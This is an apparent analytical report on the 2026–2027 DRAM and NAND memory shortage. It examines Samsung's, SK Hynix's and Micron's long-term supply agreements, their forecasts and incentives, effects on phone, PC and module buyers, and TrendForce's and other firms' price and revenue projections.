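Customers also provided $22 billion in security for the first 16 agreements, about $18 billion of it in cash and the rest in letters of credit (bank guarantees). The cash is not a prepayment, because Micron can use it freely but has to return it, mostly in the second half of the term. If a customer fails to buy, Micron can deduct money from the deposit. Sumit Sadana, Micron's chief business officer, told analysts that the agreements have no exit clause and that a customer that loses its deposit still has to pay for the volumes it promised to buy, according to AllMind's transcript. Fortune (2026) wrote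 that customers who walk away do not get their money back, which makes leaving sound easier than it is. The makers signed these agreements in a rising market and have not yet had to enforce them in a slump.

SK Hynix uses a similar structure. *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권, 2026) reports that the company had signed agreements with 14 customers by late October, usually for five years. Prices follow the market within an agreed range, and deposits help ensure that planned purchases become orders. Samsung said in July that it had finalised agreements with its five largest data-centre customers and was close to signing five more, Burke and colleagues reported. The makers have disclosed the general terms, but not the price limits or the volume each customer reserved.

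### How much of 2027 was committed

In August PCGamesN relayed a report by the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had sold out their 2027 production of DRAM, including HBM. Most figures from the makers and KB Securities are lower.

| Maker | Date in 2026 | Share committed | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | July | 60–70% of capacity | Its target for multi-year agreements |
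| All three | August | All DRAM and HBM for 2027 | Production allocated to customers |
| Micron | September | Over 75% of 2027 output | Customer commitments |
| Samsung | October | 80% of 2027 memory output | KB Securities' estimate of five-year agreements and HBM commitments |
| SK Hynix | October | Over 50% of capacity for 2027 and 2028 | Signed long-term agreements |
| SK Hynix | October | Effectively all DRAM and HBM to 2029 | Signed agreements and customers' purchase plans |

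SK Hynix gave both figures on the same call, and they largely explain the difference. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports the share under long-term agreements. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"* (박, 2026) explains that the company reached "sold out" by adding volumes still under discussion, based on customers' specific purchase plans. SK Hynix intended to keep long-term agreements at about half of capacity and adjust the rest to the market. Customers can still change their purchase plans, but take-or-pay terms make the agreements expensive to change.

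A maker that is "sold out" may have allocated some of its output to phone makers, PC makers or distributors rather than AI companies. It would have nothing left for a new customer, but an existing customer might still receive most of what it ordered.

By the end of September, Micron had 26 agreements with minimum revenue of about $150 billion, and customers had committed $32 billion in security, according to 鲍 (2026), in *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%*. Micron expected these agreements to bring in at least 35 percent of its revenue through 2030. Customers had committed to more than 75 percent of its 2027 output, so some of that output was probably sold under shorter contracts.

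Samsung's target was part of a deliberate change in how it sells memory. *Samsung* (Chen, 2026) reported the target from the July call. Samsung also predicted on the call that the shortage would worsen in 2027. It said it would keep enough capacity for customers without multi-year contracts. In October, Kim Dong-won of KB Securities estimated that five-year agreements covered 70 percent of Samsung's planned conventional DRAM and NAND flash output, the top of Samsung's own range, and that separate commitments covered all its HBM (EconoTimes, *KB Securities Estimates Samsung Has Booked 80% of 2027 Memory Output*, 2026).

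These shares add up to 80 percent only if HBM is a third of Samsung's output, since 1/3 + 0.7 × 2/3 = 0.8. HBM cannot be a third of the bits, because at the wafer shares KB Securities expected for 2027 it would be roughly 14 percent of DRAM bits. Customers would then have reserved about 74 percent of Samsung's DRAM bits, and a little less of its total memory bits, including NAND flash. The 80 percent is therefore probably a share of revenue. For a PC maker, the more useful figure is the 30 percent of conventional output that Samsung had not yet committed.

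Weighted by DRAM revenue, the three makers' figures (80 percent for Samsung, 75 for Micron and 50 for SK Hynix) average roughly 70 percent. This is probably a little low, because some of SK Hynix's 2027 HBM may fall outside its long-term agreements. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026) reported that the company had also settled volumes and prices for that HBM. If CXMT and the smaller makers had reserved nothing, the worldwide share would be about 61 percent.

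NAND makers had committed less of their output than DRAM makers. SanDisk had allocated 50 percent of its 2027 bit output and 67 percent of its 2028 bit output to long-term agreements, while Kioxia was aiming for 50 percent in 2028. SSD buyers therefore had more suppliers with uncommitted output than RAM buyers did.

### Why the remaining buyers go shorter

Suppose makers produce 100 units in 2027 and customers want 110. The market as a whole is then 9 percent short. If customers with agreements want 80 units and receive them all, everyone else wants 30 and gets 20, a shortfall of a third.

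If customers with agreements take a fraction *r* of output and total demand exceeds output by a fraction *g*, the shortfall for everyone else is *g*/(1 + *g* − *r*) of their demand.

| Demand above output | Shortfall, whole market | Rest of market, 50% reserved | Rest of market, 70% reserved | Rest of market, 80% reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 9.1% | 14.3% | 20.0% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 16.7% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
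| 20% | 16.7% | 28.6% | 40.0% | 50.0% |

The formula assumes that customers with agreements want nothing more. But Sadana said Micron's agreements gave customers less than they would have liked, for conventional DRAM as well as HBM. Kim Dong-won said hyperscalers were competing for the 20 percent of Samsung's output that was not yet committed. If hyperscalers account for 10 of the 30 units of remaining demand in the example and outbid everyone else, the other buyers get only half of the 20 units they want.

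Some makers of phones, PCs and cars will do better than this because they have supply agreements. Micron's first 16 agreements included customers in consumer devices and nine smaller car suppliers. A company's supply depends mainly on whether it was large enough or early enough to sign an agreement, rather than on whether it buys memory for AI.

Buyers without agreements may also pay more. The contract price of server DDR5 would rise about 22 percent between the second and fourth quarters of 2026, based on the midpoints of TrendForce's estimates. A customer paying Micron's ceiling price, set at second-quarter prices, would then pay about 18 percent less in the fourth quarter than one paying the contract price.

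High prices eventually reduce how much memory the remaining buyers order. If prices rise until those buyers order only 20 units instead of 30, suppliers can fill every order, but manufacturers build fewer devices or put less memory in them. The shortage is then visible in prices and device shipments, but not in a comparison of orders with deliveries.

### What module makers reported

Module makers have good information about what is left for smaller buyers, but they also profit from a shortage. When prices rise, they sell modules made from chips they bought more cheaply, and warnings of worse to come encourage their customers to order early.

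The most drastic forecast came from Apacer, whose chief executive said in July that the supply of DRAM chips to module makers could fall by more than 70 percent in 2027 (Uko 2026, *DRAM chip supply to module makers could drop by more than 70%*). Total supply need not fall much for this to happen. If module makers received 5 percent of the world's DRAM and other buyers took 3.5 percentage points of that, module makers would lose 70 percent of their supply with no change in the total. Apacer had stockpiled $383 million of memory and was raising another $124 million to secure more. It evidently believed its forecast enough to spend money on it, but it also needed investors to believe it, and its stockpile would gain value if prices rose.

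*Adata boss predicts memory shortages and soaring DRAM prices will persist* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Adata's chairman said the same month that the shortage could last another decade despite the makers' new factories. A module maker can learn little about the 2030s from its order book, and the industry's earlier booms usually reversed within one or two years. Adata had also enlarged its NAND inventory, so it stood to gain if buyers believed him.

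In September, Team Group's general manager, Gerry Chen, expected long-term agreements to worsen the imbalance between supply and demand in 2027 (Han, 2026, *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*). He was probably right about his own part of the market. Across the whole market, agreements redistribute a shortage and worsen it only if customers reserve more than they use.

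On 2 November he told investors that the worst period would last from then until the end of June 2027, and that supply and demand would not balance before the second half of 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). He also said that Team Group was already short of chips: "We have contracts but can't get enough volume." The company bought the missing chips on the spot market at 30 to 50 percent above the contract price. If it received 60 percent of its chips under contract and paid 40 percent extra for the rest, its average cost would rise by 16 percent. His account of these purchases is more useful evidence than his forecast because it describes what has already happened and shows how little protection an ordinary contract gives in a shortage.

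Team Group's accounts, however, do not yet show that it is short of chips. Its third-quarter revenue rose nearly 34 percent from the previous quarter to a record NT$10.14 billion, while TrendForce estimated that conventional DRAM contract prices rose 13–18 percent. Unless the company's own prices rose much faster than that, it sold more memory, or more expensive products, than in the spring. Its gross margin rose from 42.8 to 49.3 percent. Although Team Group is known for selling RAM to consumers, business customers accounted for 64.6 percent of its revenue in the first nine months, up from 24.6 percent a year earlier, and the consumer share fell from about three quarters to about a third.

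In late October, unnamed industry sources told DigiTimes that DRAM supply from the leading makers would shrink by 30 to 50 percent for the next two or three quarters (Han, 2026, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*). The sources were more likely describing deliveries to buyers without long-term agreements, which could fall that much even while total output grows. They can hardly have meant the makers' total shipments, because SK Hynix expected its M15X factory to reach full capacity at the end of the year, as 권 and 박 reported, and Samsung's memory lines had run at full capacity through September.

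### Fewer phones and PCs

Micron's phone and PC unit shipped fewer bits in the quarter that ended in late May 2026 than in the previous quarter, while its cloud unit shipped more. Higher prices still raised the phone and PC unit's revenue by 49 percent. Its gross margin was 87 percent, compared with 83 percent in the cloud unit, so Micron did not need to favour cloud customers to earn a high margin. Device makers may have bought less because they could not pass on the cost, or Micron may have given priority to customers it wanted long-term agreements with.

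IDC expected worldwide smartphone shipments to fall 16.7 percent in 2026, a forecast that Herbst still cited in November. Burke and colleagues also give IDC's price forecast, an average of $581 per phone, up 27.6 percent in a year. If both forecasts hold, people would spend about 6 percent more on phones and get a sixth fewer of them. The average price rises because the same phones cost more and because cheap models, whose buyers can least afford to pay extra, make up a smaller share of shipments.

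In June, Micron expected the same pattern for PCs, with fewer units but higher industry revenue. Even the largest buyers raised prices. Apple increased them across its MacBooks and iPads, and it reportedly cut component orders for the iPhone 18 Pro models after adding $100 to their starting prices.

Microsoft raised Xbox prices by $100 to $150 in August, saying that the cost of console memory and storage had risen more than 2.5-fold and that it expected the cost to double again by autumn 2027. Unlike a module maker, a console maker loses money when memory gets more expensive, but a gloomy forecast also helps it justify a price increase.

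These manufacturers can also put less memory in each device, so their memory purchases can fall by more than their shipments. If a company sells 16.7 percent fewer phones and puts 10 percent less memory in each, it buys 25 percent less memory.

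## What Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron said about 2027

In July 2026, about two months before KB Securities published its report, SK Hynix and Samsung both said the memory shortage would be worse in 2027 than in 2026. Micron said the same on 30 September, three weeks after the report. By early December, none of the three had softened its forecast, and Micron had made its own more severe.

### From June to October

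Kwak Noh-jung, SK Hynix's chief executive, spoke to Reuters on 10 July, the day the company's shares began trading on Nasdaq. He predicted that 2027 would be the worst year ever for memory supply and that demand would outpace supply even beyond 2030, according to TechSpot's *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027* (2026). 杨's *SK海力士CEO：2027年将迎来史上最严重存储芯片短缺* gives a narrower version of the second prediction, in which Kwak expects demand to stay above SK Hynix's own capacity. Other makers could still have chips to spare, so this version does not imply a worldwide shortage.

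Kwak repeated his forecast on 27 August, eleven days before the KB Securities report, at the groundbreaking of an HBM packaging plant in Indiana. He saw no clear sign of a downturn and expected supply to stay tight until the end of 2030 (황, *곽노정 "메모리 공급 부족 2030년까지⋯美 추가 투자도 열려 있어*, 2026), but conceded that nobody knows exactly how long the shortage will last (Borecraft, *SK hynix CEO says the memory shortage runs through the end*, 2026). On 28 October, with its third-quarter results, SK Hynix again expected demand to exceed supply through 2030 (Evertiq, *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030*, 2026). In October 2025, the company had forecast tight supply only for HBM, and only through 2027 (Asiae, *SK Hynix*, 2025).

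In Indiana, Kwak also argued that the next downturn would be milder than earlier ones. More AI memory is now made to a customer's design, and SK Hynix works with the customer from the start of development, so it learns earlier how many chips the customer will need. This is a reasonable argument for HBM, but DDR5 and NAND flash are still mostly standard products. A maker also can't easily sell custom chips to someone else if the customer cancels.

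On Samsung's second-quarter earnings call, Jaejune Kim, an executive vice president in its memory business, said the shortage would be more severe in 2027 than in 2026 and last through 2028, as Chen reported on 30 July. Samsung maintained this forecast on its third-quarter call on 29 October. The Irish Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening* (2026) covers the outlook for 2027, and 권's *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수* (2026) covers the outlook for 2028.

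Samsung gave two reasons on that call for expecting supply to be tight in 2028. It thought capital spending would rise sharply in 2027 but add little to the bits produced in 2028, because a new factory takes so long to build and bring into production. It also said that HBM4E and HBM5, the generations after HBM4, would have larger dies and more layers of metal wiring, so each bit of HBM would displace more conventional DRAM than before. The first reason applies to new buildings but not to all equipment. For example, the machines SK Hynix plans to install at Yongin in 2027 should produce chips in 2028.

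Micron's outlook changed the most. On its June call, the company expected tight conditions to last beyond 2027 but industry supply to "improve gradually in 2028". On 30 September its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expected "greater tightness in the industry in 2027 and in 2028 versus 2026", as quoted in Slashdot's *Micron Projects Tightening RAM Shortages Through 2028 As It Generates Record Profit* (2026). Both statements can be true if supply improves but demand grows faster, though the later one is gloomier for buyers. Both times, Mehrotra said he could not see when supply would catch up with demand.

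*Micron Blew Past Estimates* (Ehsan, 2026) also quotes him as saying that conditions would be "much tighter in fiscal 2027 and 2028". Micron's fiscal 2027 began in early September 2026, so that period had already started when he spoke.

### Direction, duration and size

The table compares the makers' latest statements with KB Securities' September report, as the Korean press summarised it.

| | KB Securities | Samsung | SK Hynix | Micron |
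|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is 2027 worse than 2026? | Yes, the tightest supply in history | Yes | Yes, the worst year in history | Yes, "much tighter" |
| By how much? | Demand grows over 10 points faster than supply | No figure | No figure | No figure for the gap |
| When does it end? | No date reported | Not before the end of 2028 | Not before the end of 2030 | No end in sight; 2028 also tighter than 2026 |
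| Evidence offered | AI spending, memory's share of it, HBM4's use of wafers, low inventories | Time needed to build factories, larger HBM dies, research firms' views | Difficult new processes, time needed to build factories | Lack of cleanrooms, HBM's use of wafers, customers' requests for more |

The three chipmakers and KB Securities all expect the shortage to continue, but the chipmakers give its minimum duration, while KB forecasts how fast it will grow. The chipmakers' dates do not support KB's growth figure, because a shortage that lasts until 2030 could be mild throughout.

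Micron came closest to giving its own number. Mehrotra blamed the tight market on a structural gap between the growth rates of DRAM supply and demand, the same measure KB Securities used, but he gave a figure only for supply. Micron expected the industry's DRAM shipments, in bits, to grow by a percentage in the low 20s in both 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026).

Mehrotra's forecast still implies a minimum for demand growth. If supply grows 22 percent in 2027, the shortfall can increase only if demand grows faster than that. If supply grows 22 percent again in 2028, it will be 49 percent higher than in 2026 (1.22 × 1.22 = 1.49), so demand must grow more than 49 percent over the two years for 2028 to be tighter than 2026. KB Securities' forecast requires demand growth of more than 32 percent in 2027 alone. Micron's forecast would be correct if demand grew one percentage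 point faster than supply, although "much tighter" suggests that Mehrotra expected a larger gap.

According to a headline shared in *Micron outlines grim outlook for DRAM supply in first earnings call* (NewMaxx, 2025), Micron's chief executive said in December 2025 that the company could meet only half to two-thirds of demand. Kim Dong-won's June estimate that makers were meeting about 50 percent of their customers' demand is at the lower end of that range. Both figures probably count what customers requested rather than what they needed.

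Samsung's short-term guidance points to faster supply growth in 2027 than most of the wafer estimates do. Samsung expected its DRAM shipments to rise 15 to 20 percent from the third quarter of 2026 to the fourth, and its NAND shipments about 15 percent, after single-digit growth in the third quarter, according to 凤凰网's *三星2027年HBM产能售罄，预计2028年DRAM供应仍将紧张* (2026). SK Hynix expected an even larger increase for the fourth quarter. Makers had so little finished stock that most of the extra shipments must come from higher output. A strong end to 2026 also raises the total for 2027. Suppose Samsung shipped 100 units of DRAM in each of the first two quarters of 2026, 105 in the third and 123 in the fourth. If it then shipped 123 a quarter throughout 2027, its total for the year would be 15 percent higher than in 2026. Memory could still run short, but the faster supply grows, the faster demand must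 grow to cause a shortage.

Samsung and Micron also made forecasts that are easier to check than "tightness". *삼성전자 "내년 실적 올해 넘는다"…HBM 완판에 2028년까지 공급난 전망* (이, 2026) reported that Samsung expected to earn more in 2027 than in 2026. Mark Murphy, Micron's finance chief, said the gross margin forecast for the first quarter of fiscal 2027, about 86 percent, would be the lowest of that financial year. Both forecasts would be hard to meet if prices fell sharply, but neither requires a historic shortage, because prices that stayed at their late-2026 level would be well above the 2026 average.

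### How independent the forecasts are

KB Securities and the makers draw on much the same information about supply, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Only the makers know how many wafers they can process, how many good chips each wafer yields and when their equipment will arrive, so analysts start their supply forecasts from what the makers disclose. For example, Kim Dong-won's statement that HBM4 takes three times the wafer capacity of conventional DRAM matches the ratio Micron gave investors in 2025 for HBM and DDR5. If the makers' guidance is wrong, every model that uses it will be wrong in the same direction.

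Samsung said on its October call that supply would stay tight in 2028, basing this on the combined opinions of market research firms. Those firms collect much of their data from Samsung and its competitors, so an investor who hears the forecast from both a research firm and Samsung may count the same evidence twice.

As support, Kwak said in July that his customers were signing long-term contracts because they believed the shortage would last longer. The contracts are real evidence of demand, since customers are risking their own money and know their plans better than any analyst does. But their beliefs about supply come partly from the chip makers, who had been telling them for months that there would not be enough.

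The agreement among the three makers is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because they sell to the same few hyperscalers. If a cloud company needs 100 units and asks each maker for 50 to be safe, the makers receive requests for 150 in total. Each can then honestly report strong demand, but all three will overestimate it.

However, research firms sometimes disagree with the makers. On its June call, Micron said that demand was well above supply for both DRAM and NAND flash, and that makers were using cleanroom space intended for NAND to produce DRAM. A month later, TrendForce expected NAND supply to exceed demand in 2027 while DRAM stayed short. TrendForce's disagreement with the industry on NAND makes its agreement on DRAM somewhat more credible. The hyperscalers' spending plans are separate evidence, although they are in dollars rather than bits.

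### What the makers gain and risk

A memory maker profits when buyers expect a shortage. Micron's revenue in the quarter that ended in early September was $54.2 billion, so a 1 percent rise in its average price would have added about $540 million, nearly all of it profit. The gain will be smaller once Micron signs all its planned long-term agreements, because it expects those with fixed prices or price ceilings to cover about 40 percent of revenue. Micron will still have a strong reason to want high prices on the other 60 percent.

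The makers also gave their forecasts for 2028 while they were negotiating with customers about that year. 鲍 reports that by late September most of Micron's talks with customers were about 2028. Samsung had completed agreements with ten large customers by the end of October and was negotiating with ten more, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. A buyer who believes that supply in 2028 will be as tight as the makers say has less reason to hold out for better terms.

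Share sales are a weaker explanation for what Kwak said in July. SK Hynix raised $26.5 billion with its American listing, but it had already sold the shares when he gave the interview, so his words could not raise the price it received. He still had reason to support the shares afterwards. SK Hynix was planning to list Solidigm, its American NAND subsidiary, and by late October its own shares had lost just over half their value since mid-year, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026).

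Before Mehrotra spoke in June, Micron's head of investor relations warned that the call would contain forward-looking statements, that actual results could differ materially and that the company had no obligation to update them. US law largely protects forecasts that come with adequate warnings of this kind, but it does not protect false statements about present facts. Micron therefore takes more legal risk by saying "more than 75% of our output is already committed for 2027" than by making a prediction about 2028, which makes the makers' statements about commitments more reliable than their forecasts.

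Memory makers can also lose business by exaggerating the shortage. A customer that expects shortages until 2030 has good reason to put less memory in its products or approve a Chinese supplier. Governments may also take an interest. Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Hynix's parent, SK Group, warned in July that the shortage could become a geopolitical issue (Moon, 2026, *South Korea’s SK chief warns AI memory shortage could turn geopolitical*). Makers also risk encouraging rivals to expand. If Samsung convinces Micron that demand will exceed supply for years, Micron has a reason to add factories that will later compete with Samsung's.

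These risks probably limit how far the makers exaggerate, but the gains are larger and come sooner. A maker risks little by predicting a shortage in 2030, because customers will have signed their contracts before anyone can check. Predicting one for 2027 is riskier, because the same customers will find out within months whether chips are hard to get.

### What their budgets commit them to

All three makers were spending more, which is better evidence of what they expected than their earnings calls. SK Hynix planned capex of at least 40 trillion won (about $30 billion) in 2026, up from roughly 30 trillion in 2025, and expected a significant increase in 2027. Samsung budgeted 84.4 trillion won for 2026, including 76.8 trillion for its chip division, which also makes logic chips. Micron planned about $11.5 billion for the first quarter of fiscal 2027 and $25 billion for the first half, with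 more than that in the second half. Its total for the year would exceed $50 billion, compared with the roughly $20 billion it had planned for fiscal 2026.

These sums are small compared with what the companies earned. SK Hynix's minimum spending for all of 2026 equals 48 percent of its operating profit in the third quarter. Samsung's chip budget for the year equals 72 percent of its chip division's profit in that quarter. Micron generated $44 billion in cash from operations in its latest quarter and put about 25 percent of it into capital spending, which left $33.2 billion.

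The lack of cleanrooms limits how fast memory makers can build, but even a maker that could count on an 80 percent operating margin until 2030 would also have a commercial reason for restraint. Suppose a maker with a quarter of the market raises its output by 4 percent, which raises world supply by 1 percent. If the market price then falls by 4 percent, the maker's revenue falls slightly (1.04 × 0.96 = 0.998), and it has paid for the new capacity as well. A maker can therefore believe fully in the shortage and still choose not to end it, so modest budgets are not evidence that the makers privately doubt their forecasts.

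Large budgets do not show that the makers are right about 2027 either, because most of the new money is for later years. Micron said the higher spending would go mainly into cleanrooms that open from late 2028. SK Hynix's Indiana plant, which will cost more than $4 billion, is due to start volume production in the second half of 2029. It will assemble HBM from DRAM wafers shipped from Korea, so it will not add to the supply of wafers. These projects show that the makers expect strong demand near the end of the decade, but the projects would make equally good sense if 2027 turned out to be an ordinary year.

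The makers can also still cut their investment. SK Hynix said in October that it would stay flexible about the scale and timing of its spending. If demand weakens, a company can stop construction, as Samsung did with P5 at Pyeongtaek in the last slump, or finish the building and delay the equipment. Micron has passed part of the risk to its customers. Murphy attributed the larger budget partly to the visibility that long-term agreements give. The customers' $32 billion in security is more than Micron planned to spend in the first half of fiscal 2027.

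In October SK Hynix announced a plan to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, two and a half times its minimum capex for 2026. Much of that money comes from one-off gains on its stake in the NAND maker Kioxia, so the plan does not mean that SK Hynix had run out of uses for its memory profits. In the same month it dropped the Solidigm listing, which was meant to fund an expansion of Solidigm's production. Kwak attributed the decision to volatile markets and falling chip shares. If Solidigm now expands more slowly, investors' fear of a glut will have reduced future NAND supply.

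## Evidence and forecasts that the shortage would ease

Darren Allan warned of a severe shortage in TechRadar on 10 September, but also mentioned that a laptop maker had just cut its memory prices. Five days later, a research firm in Beijing forecast that the shortage would shrink in 2027. By the end of November, TrendForce expected a surplus of NAND flash in 2027, though not of DRAM.

### Framework's cheaper modules

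Framework makes laptops that owners can repair and upgrade. The Intel version of its Laptop 13 Pro uses LPCAMM2 modules, which are replaceable modules of low-power DRAM (LPDDR5X). On 22 July the company raised the price of a 32GB module from $439 to $800 and of a 64GB module from $849 to $1,600, according to TechSpot's *Framework nearly doubles Laptop 13 Pro memory prices overnight* (2026). A supplier had quoted Framework more than twice the price of the previous shipment. Nirav Patel, the chief executive, said absorbing the increase would threaten the company's ability to operate.

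On 9 September Framework cut its 32GB and 64GB memory prices for the new Laptop 13 Pro after buying what it called a "limited quantity" of Micron modules at lower cost, according to Tom's Hardware's *Framework cuts 32GB and 64GB memory prices for new Laptop 13 Pro*. Framework refunded the difference to customers whose laptops had already shipped and offered the lower prices on pending orders up to the tenth production batch.

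One purchase by a small company is poor evidence about the market. Framework had expected its costs to rise by a low-to-mid double-digit percentage between the second and third quarters, and TrendForce's estimate for LPDDR5X contract prices was similar, at 8–13 percent. The July quote was therefore far above what large buyers were paying, and Framework could find a cheaper batch without any fall in the market price. For example, if a small company is quoted $210 in July and finds a batch at $150 in September, its price falls 29 percent, even if the price large buyers pay rose 10 percent, from $100 in spring to $110 in summer.

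A shortage can ease if customers accept laptops with less memory. In July, Framework had enough modules for every outstanding order but too few large ones, so it changed later 64GB orders to 32GB and some 32GB orders to 16GB.

### Sigmaintell's forecast

The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expected the gap between memory supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 because DRAM capacity was growing and demand was shifting (Chiang, *Sigmaintell*, 15 September 2026). It expected the memory market to keep growing through 2028, with a possible downturn in 2029 as new kinds of AI applications change what buyers need.

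A shortage narrows only if supply grows faster than demand, so Sigmaintell and KB Securities disagree about which will grow faster. The size of their disagreement depends on how large the shortage is at the start. With supply 10 percent short of demand in 2026 and growing 22 percent in 2027, about the rate Micron expected, the shortfall would halve if demand grew 15.6 percent. If supply started only 1.5 percent short, as TrendForce estimated for DRAM, demand could grow 21 percent and the shortfall would halve. KB Securities' growth gap would require demand to grow more than 32 percent in both cases.

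Sigmaintell must also have assumed more supply than Kim Dong-won did in July. His wafer forecast and HBM's growing share together imply supply growth of roughly 8.5 percent. At that rate, a 10 percent shortfall would halve only if demand grew by no more than 2.8 percent, which is hard to imagine while AI companies are still building data centres.

The timetable for new factories counts against Sigmaintell's first reason, at least for the first half of 2027, because most of the large sites start meaningful output late that year or in 2028. Its second reason has more support, since Chinese cloud companies began to cut their 2027 memory orders within weeks of the forecast. New supply also makes the possible downturn in 2029 plausible, because Samsung's P5, Micron's two Idaho factories and the rest of SK Hynix's first Yongin factory should all be producing by then.

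DigiTimes published the opposite forecast twelve minutes after Sigmaintell's, in Han's article on the module maker Team Group. Both forecasts can be right, because module makers depend on the supply left over after long-term agreements. Suppose demand exceeds output by 10 percent in 2026 and by 5 percent in 2027, while the share of output reserved under agreements rises from 50 to 80 percent. The shortfall across the whole market would fall from 9.1 to 4.8 percent of demand, but for buyers without agreements it would rise from 16.7 to 20 percent of their demand.

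### Why NAND flash can recover before DRAM

In July, TrendForce estimated that NAND flash was scarcer than DRAM in 2026, with a deficit of 4–5 percent according to Circuits Assembly's *NAND Flash Shortages to Ease in Second Half of 2027*, compared with 1–2 percent for DRAM. But it expected NAND flash to move into surplus in the second half of 2027 while the DRAM shortage grew.

NAND makers have more ways than DRAM makers to raise output without new buildings. A conventional DRAM chip has one layer of memory cells, so its maker has to shrink the cells to fit more on a wafer. NAND makers stack cells in hundreds of layers, and a chip with 400 layers holds a third more bits than one of the same area with 300. Adding layers makes each wafer take longer to process, which offsets part of the gain. Makers can also store four bits in each cell (quad-level cell, or QLC) instead of three. QLC is slower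 and wears out sooner, but it suits data-centre drives that servers mostly read from. If makers switch a fifth of their cells from three bits to four, total output rises 6.7 percent.

These gains multiply. If extra layers add 12 percent more bits per wafer, QLC adds 5 percent and the number of wafers rises 8 percent, output grows 27 percent (1.12 × 1.05 × 1.08 = 1.27). The three individual figures are illustrative, but the total is in the middle of TrendForce's range of 25–30 percent for 2027.

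In 2026, NAND makers had relied mainly on denser chips to increase output. TrendForce expected new factories, including Chinese ones, to increase it as well in 2027. NAND makers also don't have to divert wafers to HBM.

Overinvestment does not explain the expected NAND surplus. TrendForce forecast that the industry's capital spending would rise 26.7 percent in 2027, to $29.9 billion, according to 권 (2026) in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*. That is about 7 percent of the NAND revenue TrendForce forecast for the year, whereas capital spending was a third of revenue before earlier gluts.

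Falling sales of phones and notebooks affect demand for NAND flash more than demand for DRAM, and TrendForce expected manufacturers to put less storage in each device to avoid raising prices. If supply met 95.5 percent of NAND demand in 2026 and then grows 25–30 percent, it will catch up unless demand grows by more than 19–24 percent. Kim Dong-won himself expected NAND demand to grow 19 percent in his July forecast, which, combined with TrendForce's supply figure, gives a balanced market or a small surplus.

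TrendForce said this forecast could prove wrong if AI agents spread much faster than expected, because data centres would then need many more fast SSDs and could absorb some of the new supply.

### TrendForce's November revision

Chinese cloud companies cut their 2027 orders for server DRAM early in the fourth quarter of 2026, and for data-centre SSDs around the middle of that quarter. Kwon adds that, besides having large stocks and lacking AI processors, the companies cut orders because their AI services were slow to earn money.

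North American buyers made up for the cut in DRAM orders but not the cut in SSD orders. When demand exceeds supply, a cut in orders may not reduce makers' sales, but it still reduces the shortage. For example, if customers want 110 units and makers produce 100, cancelling orders for 5 units leaves sales at 100 but lowers the shortfall from 9.1 to 4.8 percent of demand.

TrendForce presented its DRAM price forecast in Seoul on 18 November, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The table shows it alongside the NAND forecast, using the midpoint of each range for the DRAM price level.

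| Quarter | General-purpose DRAM, change on previous quarter | DRAM price level (Q3 2026 = 100) | NAND flash contract price, change on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% | 113 | +8–13% |
| Q1 2027 | +5–10% | 121 | 0 to −5% |
| Q2 2027 | +3–8% | 128 | Falling for all products |
| Q3 2027 | 0–5% | 131 | Falling |
| Q4 2027 | 0–5% | 134 | Falling |

Counterpoint also expected DRAM price rises to shrink and prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027. For NAND flash, TrendForce had lowered its fourth-quarter estimate to the 8–13 percent in the table. In July it had expected the NAND market to loosen in the second half of 2027, but in November it expected prices to start falling in the first quarter of that year. It also found that the Chinese maker YMTC had become more flexible in price negotiations.

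On 25 November TrendForce lowered its 2027 revenue forecasts to $1,153 billion for DRAM and $419.3 billion for NAND flash, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). Neither figure is low compared with TrendForce's earlier forecasts. TrendForce's *AI Architecture Evolution Set to Drive Memory Market Revenue* (2026), from January, covers all memory, while its May forecast covers only DRAM. The November figures for 2026 in the table are calculated from the growth rates TrendForce gave.

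| Forecast | Covers | 2026 | 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | All memory | $552 billion | $843 billion | 53% |
| May | DRAM | $619 billion | $903 billion | 46% |
| November | DRAM | $682 billion | $1,153 billion | 69% |
| November | NAND flash | $325 billion | $419 billion | 29% |
| November | All memory | $1,007 billion | $1,572 billion | 56% |

The lowered DRAM forecast for 2027 is 28 percent above the one from May. 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026) states that both November figures are below TrendForce's previous forecasts, so the firm must have raised its DRAM forecast well above $1,153 billion after May and then reversed part of the increase. The new total for all memory is also 46 percent above the $1,075.5 billion that Gartner forecast in August.

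These changes also show how uncertain such forecasts are. TrendForce's estimate of memory revenue in 2026 rose by more than 80 percent between January and November of that year. Its errors during the boom were mostly underestimates, as with the price forecast for late 2025. It may also underestimate a fall, so its record is no reason to dismiss the weaker outlook for NAND flash.

TrendForce's NAND figures imply a steeper fall in prices than its first-quarter range suggests. If makers sell 25–30 percent more bits and revenue rises 29 percent, the average price per bit in 2027 will be about the same as in 2026. But NAND prices rose so much during 2026 that the fourth-quarter price is about 26 percent above the year's average, based on the midpoints of TrendForce's quarterly estimates. To keep the yearly averages equal, prices would have to fall about 13 percent a quarter from the second quarter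 of 2027. They would end the year roughly a third lower than at the end of 2026, but still more than double their level at the end of 2025. If makers sold only 20 percent more bits, a decline of about 9 percent a quarter would produce the same revenue growth.

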